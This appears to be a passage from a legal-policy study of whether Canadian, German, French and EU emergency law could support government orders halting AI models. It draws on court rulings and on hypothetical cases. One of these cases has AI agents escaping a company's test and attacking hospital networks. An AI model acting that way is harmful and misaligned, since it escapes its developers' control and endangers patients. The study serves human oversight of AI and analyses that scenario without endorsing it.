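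Rouleau also recommended removing the CSIS definition from the Emergencies Act, but the Act still contained it in May 2026. A new definition that did not depend on motive would make public order emergencies much more useful against AI agents.

In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court reached the opposite conclusion, in cases brought by two civil liberties groups and two protesters. He held that the cabinet could not use the Act just because it was convenient or might work better than other tools. Police had dealt with most of the blockades under ordinary law. At the Coutts border crossing in Alberta, they had found 14 firearms, arrested 11 people and charged four of them with conspiracy to commit murder. The danger of serious violence there was real, but police had contained it, and Mosley found no evidence of a similar group elsewhere.

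Mosley also expressed sympathy for the ministers, and said that he might have agreed with them if he had been at the cabinet table.

The Federal Court of Appeal unanimously upheld his ruling in January 2026. According to CityNews' *Feds appealing use of Emergencies Act during 'Freedom Convoy' at Supreme Court* (2026), the court found that the government "did not have reasonable grounds to believe that a national emergency existed". The court's public summary, *2026 FCA 6* (2026), adds that the government had not shown that there was a threat to national security as the Act defines it, or that existing laws could not resolve the situation.

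The parties mostly agreed about the facts. Rouleau and the judges disagreed largely about what makes existing law inadequate. Rouleau gave great weight to the authorities' failure to end the occupation of Ottawa with the powers they had. The judges were less willing to conclude that existing powers were inadequate because the authorities had used them poorly. According to Lawfare, both courts treated the Act's definitions as binding limits, while the government had wanted more room for interpretation.

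Rouleau's view may be fairer to ministers, who must rely on the police forces they actually have. But his conclusion doesn't bind the courts, so lawyers drafting a halt order would have to follow the judges' rulings.

### The evidence a cabinet would need

The bill that became the Emergencies Act originally let the cabinet declare an emergency if it was "of the opinion" that one existed. Parliament changed this to require a belief "on reasonable grounds", and Mosley took the change as a sign that Parliament expected courts to review the decision. Courts generally consider only the evidence that the decision-makers had at the time, so a cabinet that halted an AI model on a hunch couldn't normally defend the order with a technical report written a month later.

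Canada's use of the Act in 2022 shows what can go wrong. On the night of 13 February, the RCMP's Commissioner wrote in an email that police had not yet used all the available tools. She later testified that she had been unable to present this view to the ministers' crisis group that day. CSIS never assessed the protests as a threat to the security of Canada under its own statute, but its director still advised Trudeau to use the Act.

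Both facts came before the courts because the judges admitted documents and testimony from Rouleau's inquiry. Although the inquiry sided with the government, it produced evidence that the government's opponents could use.

The same thing could happen after a halt order. If government evaluators had written that a model was not dangerous enough to stop, a judge would probably see their note eventually. The cabinet may disagree with its own experts, but it should record its reasons before it signs the order. In Case A, officials could do this in an hour by listing the failing hospitals, the evidence linking the attack to the data centre and anything the investigators were unsure about.

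Officials would also need to explain in the file why a search warrant would take too long and why Ontario could not close the building itself. The Act doesn't require them to try every other law first, which would be absurd while hospitals were failing. The file should also record whether officials had asked the operator to disconnect the agents voluntarily. If the operator was already doing so, the government would struggle to show that it needed emergency powers.

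### Orders broader than the threat

The courts also found that parts of the 2022 rules breached the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. According to the Federal Court of Appeal's summary, the ban on assemblies breached freedom of expression because it criminalized even protesters who were not breaching the peace themselves. Canadian Lawyer reports that Mosley had also objected to applying the measures throughout Canada when less restrictive alternatives were available. Ministers would make a similar mistake if they responded to Case A by suspending every large AI model in the country.

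An AI company would have fewer rights to rely on in Canada than in Britain, since the Charter does not protect property. It does protect companies as well as people against unreasonable searches, and the Economic Order failed because it breached this protection. The order made banks tell the authorities about property they had "reason to believe" belonged to someone involved in the protests, and it required no warrant or set procedure. The appeal court called the government's handling of this ad hoc and confused.

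An order requiring a cloud company to report any customer who might be running the agents would have much the same defect. A safer draft would let the company suspend suspicious accounts immediately but require police to get a warrant for the customers' records. It would also specify what evidence justifies a suspension and how a customer could quickly challenge a mistaken one.

Broad orders would cost money too. The Act requires the government to pay reasonable compensation to anyone who suffers loss because of an emergency measure, although the cabinet can make regulations limiting who qualifies and how much they receive. In Case A, most claims would probably come from the data centre's other customers. In Case C, every company that had to stop training could claim compensation, and two years of lost work at a frontier developer would be extremely expensive.

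### A final ruling more than five years later

The emergency lasted nine days. The Federal Court ruled almost two years after it ended, and the Federal Court of Appeal almost four years after it ended. The government then applied to the Supreme Court of Canada, which agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear the case. The docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) lists filing deadlines up to May 2027 but no hearing date, so the final ruling will come more than five years after the emergency ended.

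The government argued that the cases no longer mattered once the measures had ended. Mosley heard them anyway, partly because a future government might otherwise take similar measures without guidance from the courts. An AI company could therefore probably challenge a halt order after it had expired. Winning might help it claim compensation but, as with the US tariffs, the ruling could come too late to undo the order's effects.

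The government is arguing in the Supreme Court that the lower courts judged it with hindsight and that their reasoning "neuters" the Act, according to CP24's *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026). The appeal court said it had relied on the record the government had at the time. But the hindsight complaint has some merit, because the judges also knew about the Commissioner's email, which the crisis group had not discussed. The Supreme Court will consider whether the cabinet and the Governor in Council, the formal decision-maker under the Act, are interchangeable for judicial review, which could affect whose knowledge the courts take into account.

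Hindsight would be a minor problem in Case A, where anyone could see the damage at the time. It would be much more serious in Case B, because by the time a court ruled, the model might have turned out to be harmless, or the halt might have prevented anyone from finding out whether it was. Unless the Supreme Court changes the law, a Canadian cabinet would have to assume that a judge will check each part of the Act's definition against the papers ministers had when they acted.

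## Why does German emergency law fit a technological crisis so poorly?

Germany has no general emergency statute like Britain's or Canada's. Its main emergency rules are in its constitution, the Basic Law. The politicians who wrote them had invasion, armed revolt and floods in mind. The rules mostly settle which police and soldiers may operate where, and very few would let the federal government give an order to an AI company. For the attack in Case A, officials would do better to use the ordinary police law of the German states.

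### Four narrow emergencies

Article 48 of the Weimar constitution of 1919 gave Germany's President a general emergency power. He could take whatever measures were necessary to restore public security, and suspend basic rights while doing so. Presidents used the power about 250 times, at first against uprisings and later to govern without a majority in parliament. In February 1933, after a fire at the parliament building, President Hindenburg used it at Hitler's request to suspend civil liberties. The Basic Law of 1949 therefore contained little on emergencies, and the Western Allies kept emergency rights in West Germany until its parliament amended the constitution in 1968. Lenz (1968) explained in *Schriftlicher Bericht des Rechtsausschusses*, a report for the parliamentary legal committee, that the government had wanted to put all internal emergencies in one article, but the committee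 attached each to the existing article closest to it in subject.

The result is four main kinds of emergency. In the table, the Bundestag is the elected parliament and the Bundesrat is the chamber that represents the state governments.

| Emergency | Trigger | Who decides | What changes in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster assistance (Article 35) | Natural disaster or grave accident | The affected state, or the federal cabinet if the danger extends to more than one state | Police, soldiers and other officials may help outside their usual area or role |
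| Internal emergency (Article 91) | Imminent danger to the existence or democratic order of the federation or a state | The affected state, or the federal cabinet if that state can't or won't act | The cabinet may take command of state police |
| State of tension (Article 80a) | Not defined | The Bundestag, by two-thirds of the votes cast | Dormant laws on defence and civil protection come into use |
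| State of defence (Articles 115a–115l) | Armed attack on German territory, or an imminent threat of one | The Bundestag, by two-thirds of the votes cast and at least half of all members, with the Bundesrat's consent | The federal parliament may legislate on state matters, and the cabinet may instruct state authorities |

Article 81 adds a "legislative emergency", but it is meant for political deadlock. For up to six months, a government that has lost its majority can pass urgent bills with the Bundesrat's consent.

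### Disaster assistance and the hijacked aircraft

Article 35 is the easiest of the four to use, because it needs no vote in the Bundestag. A state facing a natural disaster or a "grave accident" (in Legislationline's published translation) may call for police from other states, the federal border police or the armed forces. If the danger extends to several states, the federal cabinet can send this help without a request, although the Bundesrat can end the deployment at any time.

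None of these helpers gains new powers over private firms. Soldiers sent to a data centre in Frankfurt would be there to support the Hesse state police, and the authorities would still need a legal basis for ordering the operator to stop the AI agents.

The Federal Constitutional Court has interpreted Article 35 mainly in disputes over the Aviation Security Act of 2005. This law let the air force force suspicious aircraft off course, fire warning shots and, as a last resort, shoot down a hijacked airliner. The Federal Constitutional Court (2006) struck down the power to shoot planes down, but it read "grave accident" broadly. The term can cover a disaster that somebody causes on purpose, and one that hasn't happened yet if officials can expect it "with near certainty".

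Case A would probably qualify on this reading once hospitals were failing in several cities. Case B, the dangerous training run, would not, because the evaluators cannot claim anything close to certainty. With a hijacked aircraft, by contrast, controllers can use its position and speed to work out roughly when it will reach a city.

In 2012 the full court let the armed forces use military weapons under Article 35, but only in narrow conditions. Justice Reinhard Gaier objected that the decision in effect amended the constitution, and the civil-liberties group Humanistische Union repeats this criticism in *Realitätsfremd, überflüssig und verfassungsrechtlich fragwürdig*. After that dispute, judges may be reluctant to read the article even more broadly to cover software.

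More importantly for AI, the Federal Constitutional Court (2012) also found that Article 35 gives the federal parliament no power to legislate. Parliament had the power to pass the Aviation Security Act only because the federation is responsible for air transport, including protection against its dangers. The judges added that weak security in one state would probably endanger others. A federal law on stopping AI would need a similar basis, most likely the federation's power over economic affairs. The judges' point about weak security would support such a law, since AI agents could move from Frankfurt to Berlin in minutes.

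The Federal Constitutional Court also held that the whole cabinet must decide to deploy the armed forces in a disaster affecting several states, even when time is short. In *Application for judicial review submitted by Bavaria and Hesse* (2013), it then struck down a provision that let the defence minister take urgent decisions alone. A British Secretary of State, by contrast, can act alone in an urgent case.

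### When the state itself is in danger

Hospital failures would hardly count as an internal emergency under Article 91, though the paralysis of ministries, courts and police forces by AI agents might. The cabinet could then take command of state police, but they would gain no new powers over a data centre. If the police were overwhelmed, soldiers could help them guard civilian property or fight organised armed insurgents, but neither task includes switching off an AI model.

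The state of tension is a little more promising. The Basic Law doesn't define it, so the Bundestag could in principle declare one over an AI attack. Some of the dormant laws would then let the government ration goods and electricity by decree, which it might use to cut a data centre's power. But parliament wrote those laws to keep the army and the population supplied, and a company could argue that shutting it down has nothing to do with supply.

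The Bundestag can also approve the use of particular defence laws without declaring a state of tension. This normally takes a simple majority, though approving compulsory labour takes a two-thirds majority. As Lenz explains, the committee wanted to stop the government from applying defence rules on its own initiative.

Of Germany's emergency regimes, a state of defence changes the normal rules the most. If the Bundestag can no longer meet, a small Joint Committee drawn from both chambers can legislate in its place. The trigger is an armed attack, and the government might argue that a foreign state had launched one if it used AI agents to cause damage comparable to that from bombs. Agents that had escaped from a company's own test would not meet the trigger, even if they disabled many hospitals.

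According to von Lewinski, a professor of public law, it is disputed whether the Basic Law's rules on external emergencies are exhaustive. If they aren't, a government might claim an unwritten power to fill the gap, much as President Truman did when he seized the steel mills. Given what happened under Article 48 of the Weimar Constitution, a German court would probably be at least as unsympathetic to that claim as the US Supreme Court was to Truman's.

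### The disaster in Anhalt-Bitterfeld

The states have their own disaster-protection laws, under which a local district usually declares the disaster. Anhalt-Bitterfeld, a district in the eastern state of Saxony-Anhalt, declared one on 9 July 2021 because hackers had knocked out its computer systems three days earlier. A spokesperson described the administration as "almost completely paralyzed" (Reuters, carried by Rappler, 2021). According to Myra Security's *The lessons from the cyber disaster in Anhalt-Bitterfeld* (2021), the district could not pay social benefits to its roughly 157,000 residents and suspended most of its work for almost two weeks. The federal cyber security agency confirmed that this was the country's first "cyber-catastrophe".

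The declaration gave the district access to federal aid for restoring its systems and finding the attackers, according to DW's *Rural German district declares disaster after cyberattack* (2021). In Saxony-Anhalt, a declaration also makes a state office responsible for organising help from outside the district, as Landesverwaltungsamt Sachsen-Anhalt's *Katastrophenfall im Landkreis Mansfeld-Südharz seit Freitag beendet* (2024) describes in connection with a later flood.

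Like the American governors who declared emergencies over ransomware, the district was helping a victim, though in this case it was also the victim itself. It could not reach the attacker and had no private company to close. State disaster laws usually let officials seal off an area and requisition labour or equipment, so a district might try to requisition part of a data centre in Case A. But legislators were thinking of boats and excavators, and a court might not accept that officials could requisition servers just to turn them off.

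Landkreis Anhalt-Bitterfeld ended the emergency on 31 January 2022, after almost seven months, much longer than a single set of British emergency regulations could last. In October 2021, the district was still telling residents in its gazette that it lacked the technical means to exchange their old paper driving licences (Landkreis Anhalt-Bitterfeld, 2021). German disaster law can therefore support a long recovery, but it gives officials little control over a company that is causing the damage.

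### What the police could order

The most useful power for Case A is the general clause in each state's police law, which lets the authorities take the measures necessary to avert a danger to public security. The danger must be concrete, which means that harm in the particular situation is sufficiently likely in the foreseeable future if nobody intervenes. The police don't have to suspect an offence or show that anyone is at fault, so it wouldn't matter that nobody had told the agents to attack.

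Suppose the agents are running in Frankfurt, which has Germany's largest concentration of data centres. The Hessian authorities could order the customer to stop the agents and the operator to suspend the accounts. If both refused, officers could disconnect the machines. Under police law, such orders normally go to whoever is causing the danger or controls the dangerous object. The authorities can burden uninvolved people only if the danger is serious and immediate and there is no better option, and the state generally has to compensate them. For example, a dentist whose appointment system ran on the same servers might be entitled to compensation.

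An order of this kind has no fixed expiry date, though the authorities must lift it when the danger has passed. It applies only within the state that issued it, so if the agents copied themselves to Berlin, the Berlin authorities would have to issue their own. Under Article 35, the federal cabinet could arrange extra police for Berlin, but it couldn't issue the order itself.

A forecast like the one in Case B would seldom amount to a concrete danger, and an order based on one could fail in court, as a nuclear shutdown order did after the Fukushima accident in Japan. In March 2011, days after the accident, the federal and state governments had Germany's seven oldest reactors shut down for three months of safety checks. Hesse ordered the energy company RWE to stop its two reactors at Biblis. In 2013 the state's highest administrative court ruled the order unlawful, partly because Hesse had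 not given RWE a hearing and partly because the facts did not meet the conditions in the nuclear statute. Hesse at least had a sectoral law and officials who had supervised reactors for decades, while a government using the general clause to stop a training run would have neither.

### From a general clause to the "emergency brake"

The pandemic showed that a general clause can support broad restrictions in a new crisis, but not indefinitely. In March 2020, the German states closed shops and restaurants under the Infection Protection Act, a sectoral law that let them take "necessary protective measures" against infectious disease. Critics argued that such a vague clause could not justify closing much of the economy, because the constitution requires parliament itself to decide the most important questions about restricting basic rights. Administrative courts mostly accepted the clause for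 a transitional period because the situation was new, but their doubts grew during the year.

In November 2020 the Bundestag added a list of specific measures to the Act, including business closures. It also required the states to give reasons for their rules and to limit them, in principle, to four weeks at a time.

The "federal emergency brake" of April 2021 went further, because it imposed restrictions directly by statute, without any official having to decide. Morrison Foerster's *‘Situation of Extreme Danger’* explains that contact limits and a 10pm curfew took effect two days after a district's seven-day infection rate rose above 100 per 100,000 people. The brake applied until 30 June, and the Constitutional Court upheld it in November.

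In *Federal pandemic emergency brake I* (2021), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that curfews and contact limits must satisfy the usual constitutional requirements "in every respect". But the court allowed for uncertainty in *School closures were permissible on the basis of the information available* (2021), where it assessed the closures on what was known in April 2021. That approach would help a government that stopped a model which later turned out to be harmless. The Canadian government is seeking the same protection from hindsight in its Supreme Court.

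The ruling came five months after the brake had expired, too late to help people who had lived under it, but it clarified what the government could do next. When it was issued, a fourth wave had pushed infections in some regions above 1,000 per 100,000, and politicians were still reluctant to order another national lockdown, according to Lex-Atlas: Covid-19's *Final decisions on the Federal Emergency Brake* (2021).

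### The same sequence for AI

In Case A, the sequence for AI would probably begin with a police order. Courts might accept the general clause as its legal basis for the first days or weeks, while the Bundestag wrote a law specifying who could halt a model and on what evidence. Parliament took about eight months to add the specific pandemic powers, but the emergency brake passed both chambers within nine days of the cabinet approving the draft.

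Courts accepted a vague legal basis for lockdown in spring 2020 largely because nobody had expected to close a whole country. They would have less reason to accept one for stopping AI. An AI company could object, as it could in Britain, that parliament had had plenty of time to legislate.

A halt law would also have to respect the basic rights in Germany's constitution, which DREDF's *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* translates. These rights include property and the freedom to pursue an occupation. They protect domestic companies as well as people, so the operator of the Frankfurt data centre could rely on them more easily than a developer in California could. Freedom of research is another obstacle. The Basic Law does not expressly permit the government to restrict it, so the government would have to show that it was protecting something of equal constitutional rank, such as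 human life. A law that restricts basic rights must also apply generally, so writing one against a single company's model would be risky. Any German law would also have to be compatible with EU law, which already regulates AI models.

A general rule might suit the two-year pause in Case C. The Bundestag could pass it as an ordinary law, without declaring an emergency, and could make it take effect automatically, as the brake did. The difficulty would be choosing the compute threshold. Health offices counted infections every day, and a rising count was evidence that more people would soon fall ill. A developer can measure a training run's computing power just as precisely, but the figure is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model will be.

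## Could France use a state of emergency or Article 16?

France could probably stop the attack in Case A, but its written emergency laws would give it limited help. The statutes let officials confine people to their homes, search buildings or put the army in charge of policing, but they don't clearly let officials stop a company's computers. Article 16 of the Constitution could cover almost any order, but the President may use it only when the state is breaking down. The government would more likely rely on the doctrine of exceptional circumstances, which French judges developed during the First World War.

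In May 2024 the Prime Minister used that doctrine to block TikTok throughout New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, annulled the block in 2025. But it explained how a government could lawfully do something similar, which makes the case a better guide to a halt order than the American rulings on restaurant closures.

### Four written regimes

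The Council of Ministers, the cabinet meeting that the President chairs, declares the first three regimes in the table by decree.

| Regime | Trigger | First period | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of emergency (1955 law) | Imminent danger from serious breaches of public order, or events amounting to a public calamity | 12 days, then a statute | Administrative courts can review each measure |
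| National security alert (2026 law) | Serious and present threat to national security, or one that calls for defence commitments or troop deployments | Two months, then a statute | Administrative courts can review each measure |
| State of siege (Article 36) | Imminent danger from a foreign war or an armed insurrection | 12 days, then Parliament's approval | Administrative courts can review each measure |
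| Article 16 | Grave threat to the state, and interruption of its constitutional authorities | No fixed limit | The Constitutional Council can give an opinion after 30 days |

### What the 1955 law could reach

Parliament passed the state of emergency law during the war in Algeria. Case A could meet the law's second trigger, since failing hospitals and frozen payments across a region might well amount to a public calamity, even if nobody caused it. But governments have declared states of emergency, including the one Parliament repeatedly extended between 2015 and 2017, over uprisings, riots and terrorism, and most of the law's powers reflect those uses.

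Under the *Loi n° 55-385 du 3 avril 1955 relative à l'état d'urgence* (Légifrance, 1955), prefects, who represent the government in each department, can ban movement at set times, and the interior minister can place people under house arrest. Either can close theatres, bars and meeting places of every kind, but a data centre is not a meeting place in the ordinary sense. A ban on movement might keep its staff at home, but the machines would keep running, as they did during the American closures in 2020.

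The search power comes closer to letting officials stop an AI system. If the decree expressly allows it, they can search a place if they have serious reasons to think a dangerous person spends time there. They can copy data connected with the threat, and take the machines away if they can't finish copying during the search, which could easily happen with a large model and its logs. But the power is designed for collecting evidence. A judge has 48 hours to decide whether investigators may examine the data, and the authorities must normally return the equipment within 15 days. The requirement of a dangerous person is also a problem, because AI agents are not people and the engineers in the building may have done nothing threatening.

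Article 10 of the 1955 law is probably more useful, because it lets the government use the state's defence requisition powers. The government could requisition the servers, or the engineers who know how to isolate them, much as a Canadian cabinet might in a public welfare emergency. It might not need a state of emergency, because a 2023 defence statute lets the Council of Ministers requisition goods and services to counter a threat to essential activities. Prefects can also requisition under ordinary law in urgent cases, when their own means are no longer enough to protect public order.

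The only power in the 1955 law aimed at online services lets the interior minister interrupt a service that incites or glorifies terrorism, which agents that break into hospital networks don't do. Parliament added this power in November 2015, when it also removed an older power to control the press, radio, cinema and theatre. *Amendement n° CL41*, by the deputies Mazetier, Fourage and colleagues, proposed restoring the older power, but they withdrew it. An AI company could argue that Parliament had considered how far the government might go in silencing a service and had limited the power to terrorism. The Conseil d'État later rejected a version of that argument in the TikTok case.

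With few exceptions, measures that officials take under a state of emergency end when it does. A statute that extends a state of emergency lapses 15 days after the government resigns or the President dissolves the National Assembly, the lower house. Two French prime ministers resigned within a month of each other in 2025, so a halt that depended on such a statute could end for reasons unrelated to AI.

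### The national security alert of August 2026

France's newest regime looks better suited to a cyber attack. *Loi n° 2026-791* (2026), a defence statute of 16 August, lets the Council of Ministers declare a "state of national security alert" if there is a serious and present threat to the continuity of activities essential to the life of the nation. Case A fits that description well.

The Conseil d'État advises the government on bills as well as judging cases. In its advice on this bill, it explained that some existing regimes assumed a situation close to war, while the state of emergency was designed around public order and did not allow a fast enough response to the threats the government had in mind. These regimes are poorly suited to an AI attack for much the same reasons.

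But the government designed the alert for a major war near Europe and simultaneous hostile actions inside France. Many of its provisions let officials build facilities and sign contracts faster. The health minister can also issue any order about the organisation of the health system that aims to keep essential activities or the armed forces going. This power would help hospitals that had lost their computers.

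Two other provisions could affect a data centre. Ministers can designate companies whose disruption would seriously endanger the economy, society or national security, and then require anyone who wants access to those companies' systems, on site or remotely, to get official permission. If they designated the operator of the data centre in Case A, they might be able to lock out the customer who had launched the agents, but the agents already running there would continue.

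Designated companies must also report any incident that could interrupt their own activity. A developer whose AI agents were attacking somebody else might have nothing to report, because its own business would be running normally. The statute contains no express power to order a site or service to stop.

In a document published by the Assemblée nationale, critics of the new regime objected that people may disagree widely about whether a threat is serious and present, whereas the state of siege has concrete conditions. A government worried about AI might welcome the vagueness because it would make the regime easier to invoke, but that would help little without a power to halt anything.

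### The state of siege and Article 16

The state of siege requires imminent danger from a foreign war or an armed insurrection. *Section VII : La légalité de crise* (2013) explains that it transfers police powers from civilian authorities to the military. Soldiers may then search homes at night, collect weapons and ban publications and meetings. According to *L'État face aux situations exceptionnelles*, no government has used it under the present Constitution, adopted in 1958. Even if a hostile state had sent the agents, a general would gain little power over software beyond what a prefect already had.

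Article 16, by contrast, doesn't list any powers. In Legislationline's English text of the *Constitution of the French Republic* (1958), the President takes "the measures demanded by these circumstances". He could order one data centre to close or every large training run in France to stop.

The President can use Article 16 only if two conditions hold at the same time. There must be a grave and immediate threat to the Republic's institutions or to the nation's independence, territory or international commitments, and the proper functioning of the constitutional authorities must have been interrupted. The President must consult the Prime Minister, the presidents of both houses of Parliament and the Constitutional Council, which reviews whether laws are constitutional, but does not have to follow their advice.

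Case A would fail the second condition, because ministers and members of Parliament could still meet while hospitals had no computers. The President would have a better argument if the agents had paralysed the government's own systems so badly that ministers could no longer issue or enforce decisions. Cases B and C would fail more clearly, since nothing would have interrupted anyone's work.

Charles de Gaulle is the only president to have used Article 16, in 1961 (see Vie publique 2022). That April, four retired generals seized control of Algiers to stop him from giving up Algeria. Even then, it was debatable whether the second condition was met, because the government and Parliament in Paris were still working. The coup collapsed within days, but de Gaulle kept his special powers until the end of September.

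Courts offer little protection against another use of Article 16. In 1962 the Conseil d'État held that it could not review the decision to use the article, or measures taken under it on subjects that the Constitution reserves for statute. A general ban on training AI models would probably be such a measure.

A 2008 constitutional amendment added a limited check. After 30 days, the president of either house, or 60 members of either, can ask the Constitutional Council whether the conditions still hold. After 60 days, the Council examines the question without waiting for a request. It publishes its opinion, but the Constitution does not require the President to follow it.

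### How the Prime Minister blocked TikTok

Riots broke out in New Caledonia on 13 May 2024 over a plan to let more people vote in its provincial elections. Several people died over the next two days, prisoners mutinied in the capital, Nouméa, and protesters set up roadblocks and attacked people who tried to pass. People used TikTok to call for violence, and its algorithms spread their posts quickly. On 14 May France's Prime Minister, Gabriel Attal, decided to block access to TikTok.

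The block took effect the next day, when the Council of Ministers also declared a state of emergency. It was easy to carry out because the territory's post and telecommunications office ran the only mobile network. The Prime Minister asked the office to block the app (Conseil d'État, 2024). He told the Conseil d'État that he had relied on exceptional circumstances, not on the terrorism power in the 1955 law. The state of emergency expired after 12 days, but the block could continue because no statute governed it, and he did not lift it until 29 May.

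Two civil liberties groups, the Ligue des droits de l'homme and La Quadrature du Net, challenged the decision, as did three individuals. The Conseil d'État's *TikTok in New Caledonia* reports that a judge first refused an urgent request to suspend the block because the applicants had not shown that it had immediate and concrete effects on them. An AI company might find such effects easier to show, since it could document its loss of customers.

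### The doctrine and its conditions

The doctrine lets officials go beyond their normal powers when a crisis makes it impossible to follow the normal rules. In 1919, for example, the Conseil d'État upheld a naval commander's wartime restrictions on prostitution in the bars of Toulon, although they went further than peacetime law would have allowed.

In its ruling of 1 April 2025, the Conseil d'État (2025) set out the modern test. The circumstances must be particularly serious, such as those that obstruct the public authorities, damage public order or immediately endanger people's health or their access to essential services. Officials can then take urgent measures if they cannot act under existing law and the measures are indispensable. Judges fully review whether these conditions were met, but they consider the situation on the day of the decision, so the government is not judged with hindsight.

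The doctrine still applies during a state of emergency. The claimants argued that the 1955 law allowed the government to interrupt online services only on terrorism grounds. The court replied that the Prime Minister could go further if neither that law nor any other gave him an adequate measure.

They also argued that European human rights law permits restrictions on speech only where the law provides for them. The court held that its own settled case law was a sufficiently foreseeable legal basis. heise online's *Without a law* criticizes the judges for explicitly justifying the government in exceeding its legal powers. That is a fair description, because legislators have never decided when a French prime minister may switch off an online service for reasons other than terrorism. The safeguards therefore come entirely from judges, after the government has acted.

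The court added stricter conditions for interrupting an entire online service, because people depend on such services to speak, work and follow politics. The interruption must be provisional, and the government may impose it only if no less restrictive technical measure is immediately available. It may last only as long as the government needs to find such a measure and put it into effect.

The TikTok block failed the last of these conditions. The court accepted that the riots were serious enough and that the Prime Minister could have interrupted TikTok temporarily while officials, perhaps with the company's help, looked for alternatives such as blocking only some of the app's features. But he had blocked the whole service indefinitely, until the disorder ended, whether or not an alternative became available. The court therefore found the measure disproportionate and annulled it, ten months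 after it had ended. The state had to pay €3,000 to each group and €3,000 to the individuals jointly.

The blocking order was flawed mostly in how it was drafted. A short fixed period and a duty to look for alternatives might have saved it, at least for its first few days. Future governments can easily include both.

### Case A in Marcoussis

Suppose investigators trace the agents to a data centre in Marcoussis, south of Paris, while hospitals across the region are losing their systems. The danger to health and essential services would closely match the court's description of exceptional circumstances. It is less clear whether existing law would be enough. If the prefect could requisition the servers that morning, the Prime Minister would not need the doctrine, and a court might say so. He would have a stronger case for using it if the agents were moving between departments or if the government's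 lawyers could not agree on what a requisition covered.

The stricter conditions would clearly apply to a chatbot that the public uses, and less clearly to agents that a single customer runs on rented machines. But cutting power to the building would also take other companies' websites offline, so the government should assume that the conditions apply. As in Slough, a careful order would start with the agents' accounts. It might disconnect the rest of the site for up to 48 hours while the operator tried to isolate the affected machines, and it would end as soon as the operator succeeded.

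Filtering dangerous requests or removing a deployed model's access to other software might be less restrictive than taking the model offline. Under the French conditions, a government could have kept Fable 5 offline in June 2026 only until Anthropic's new classifier was ready, or for less time if switching off one feature would have been enough.

Blocking a foreign model across mainland France would also be harder than blocking TikTok in New Caledonia. The mainland has four mobile network operators and many internet providers, and users can get around a block with a virtual private network, which makes their traffic appear to come from another country. Disconnecting machines in Marcoussis would avoid that problem.

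The best precedent for Case B is from 1976, when the authorities in Guadeloupe, a French territory in the Caribbean, evacuated more than 70,000 people because the volcano La Soufrière seemed about to erupt violently. It never did, but in 1983 the Conseil d'État accepted that the risk had justified exceptional measures. So French law allows such measures before a disaster happens. However, the volcano was already throwing out steam and ash, and people could feel the earthquakes. A training run gives no comparable outward sign. Also, if evaluators expect trouble within months, the government has time to ask Parliament for a law. A two-year pause, as in Case C, could hardly count as a provisional response to the needs of the moment.

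### From exceptional circumstances to a statute in March 2020

France's response to Covid shows how the government can rely on the doctrine of exceptional circumstances until Parliament acts. On 14 March 2020 the health minister closed restaurants, cinemas and most shops under the public health code, which allowed him to take proportionate measures against an epidemic. Two days later the Prime Minister ordered people to stay at home, in a decree that cited both the code and the exceptional circumstances of the epidemic. Lawyers doubted that the code alone could authorise a national lockdown. On 22 March the Conseil d'État accepted that the Prime Minister could issue such rules under his own powers.

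The government did not use the 1955 law, even though an epidemic could plausibly count as a public calamity. The law's powers, such as house arrest and police searches, would not have done much against a virus. On 18 March the Council of Ministers approved a bill for a new regime, the state of health emergency, and Parliament passed it four days later. The President signed it on 23 March, a week after the lockdown decree.

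The new statute declared a health emergency for two months. It let the Council of Ministers declare later ones by decree, but only another statute could extend them beyond one month. The government's listed powers included confining people, closing premises and requisitioning goods. The Prime Minister could also limit freedom of enterprise by any other regulatory measure needed to end the health disaster. A similar clause in an AI statute could support a halt order, but the 2020 clause applied only to threats to public health, and Parliament let the whole regime expire in the summer of 2022.

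In Case A, the government could follow the same sequence, disconnecting the agents under the doctrine on the first day and sending Parliament a bill within the week. France could move quickly in 2020 partly because other countries were already using the powers it needed, which made them easy to list. No country has yet tried out powers for halting AI that French legislators could copy in four days.

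## Could the European Union order a halt under its emergency instruments?

The European Union could perhaps ban an AI model temporarily under Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which lets national governments act together in an economic crisis without a vote in the European Parliament. The ban could apply in all 27 member states at once, but it would probably come too late for the first days of an attack. The EU also has no officers of its own who could enter a data centre and disconnect the machines. Its other general emergency instrument, the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, includes no power to stop an AI system and might hinder a government that tried to stop one.

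### What Article 122 allows

Article 122 has two paragraphs (European Union 2012). The first lets the Council, where ministers from the member states vote, adopt "measures appropriate to the economic situation" in a spirit of solidarity between member states, particularly if there are severe difficulties in the supply of certain products, notably energy. The second lets the Council give money to a member state in serious difficulty because of a natural disaster or an exceptional occurrence beyond its control. In 2010 the EU used this power to set up a fund that later lent to Ireland and Portugal. In Case A the second paragraph might help a government pay to rebuild its hospitals' computer systems, but only the first could support a halt order.

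The Council can act only on a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive, and only by a qualified majority, normally 15 of the 27 member states with at least 65% of the EU's population. A country that wanted to protect its own AI company could not block a ban alone. The original version of the first paragraph, in the 1957 Treaty of Rome, required a unanimous vote, according to a European Parliament briefing (2025).

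### From energy prices to Russian assets

The Council has used Article 122(1) for increasingly varied purposes. In October 2022, after Russia cut gas supplies to Europe, the Council capped the revenues of many electricity producers at €180 per megawatt-hour and imposed a levy on the unusually high profits of oil, gas and coal companies. These rules placed heavy burdens on private firms, but they dealt with energy, the only product the article names.

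In May 2025 the Council used Article 122 to create Security Action for Europe (SAFE), which offers member states up to €150 billion in loans for buying defence equipment. This use of the article was far removed from energy shortages. But borrowing under SAFE is voluntary, so it is a weak precedent for giving orders to companies.

The closest precedent for a halt order is *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600*, adopted in December 2025, which forbids any transfer of the Russian central bank's assets and reserves and binds the private financial institutions that hold them. Governments had already frozen the assets under sanctions that needed unanimous renewal every six months. According to Belga's *Russian central bank challenges indefinite asset freeze before EU court*, the new measure was meant to stop a single government from releasing the assets by vetoing a renewal.

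The Council had to present this as an economic measure. It argued that Russia would use the money to continue its war and intensify its "hybrid" campaign against EU countries, including sabotage and cyber attacks, and that both would damage the European economy. The ban continues until Russia ends the war, pays reparations and no longer poses a serious risk to the EU's economy, although the Commission must review it every year.

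### What the courts have decided

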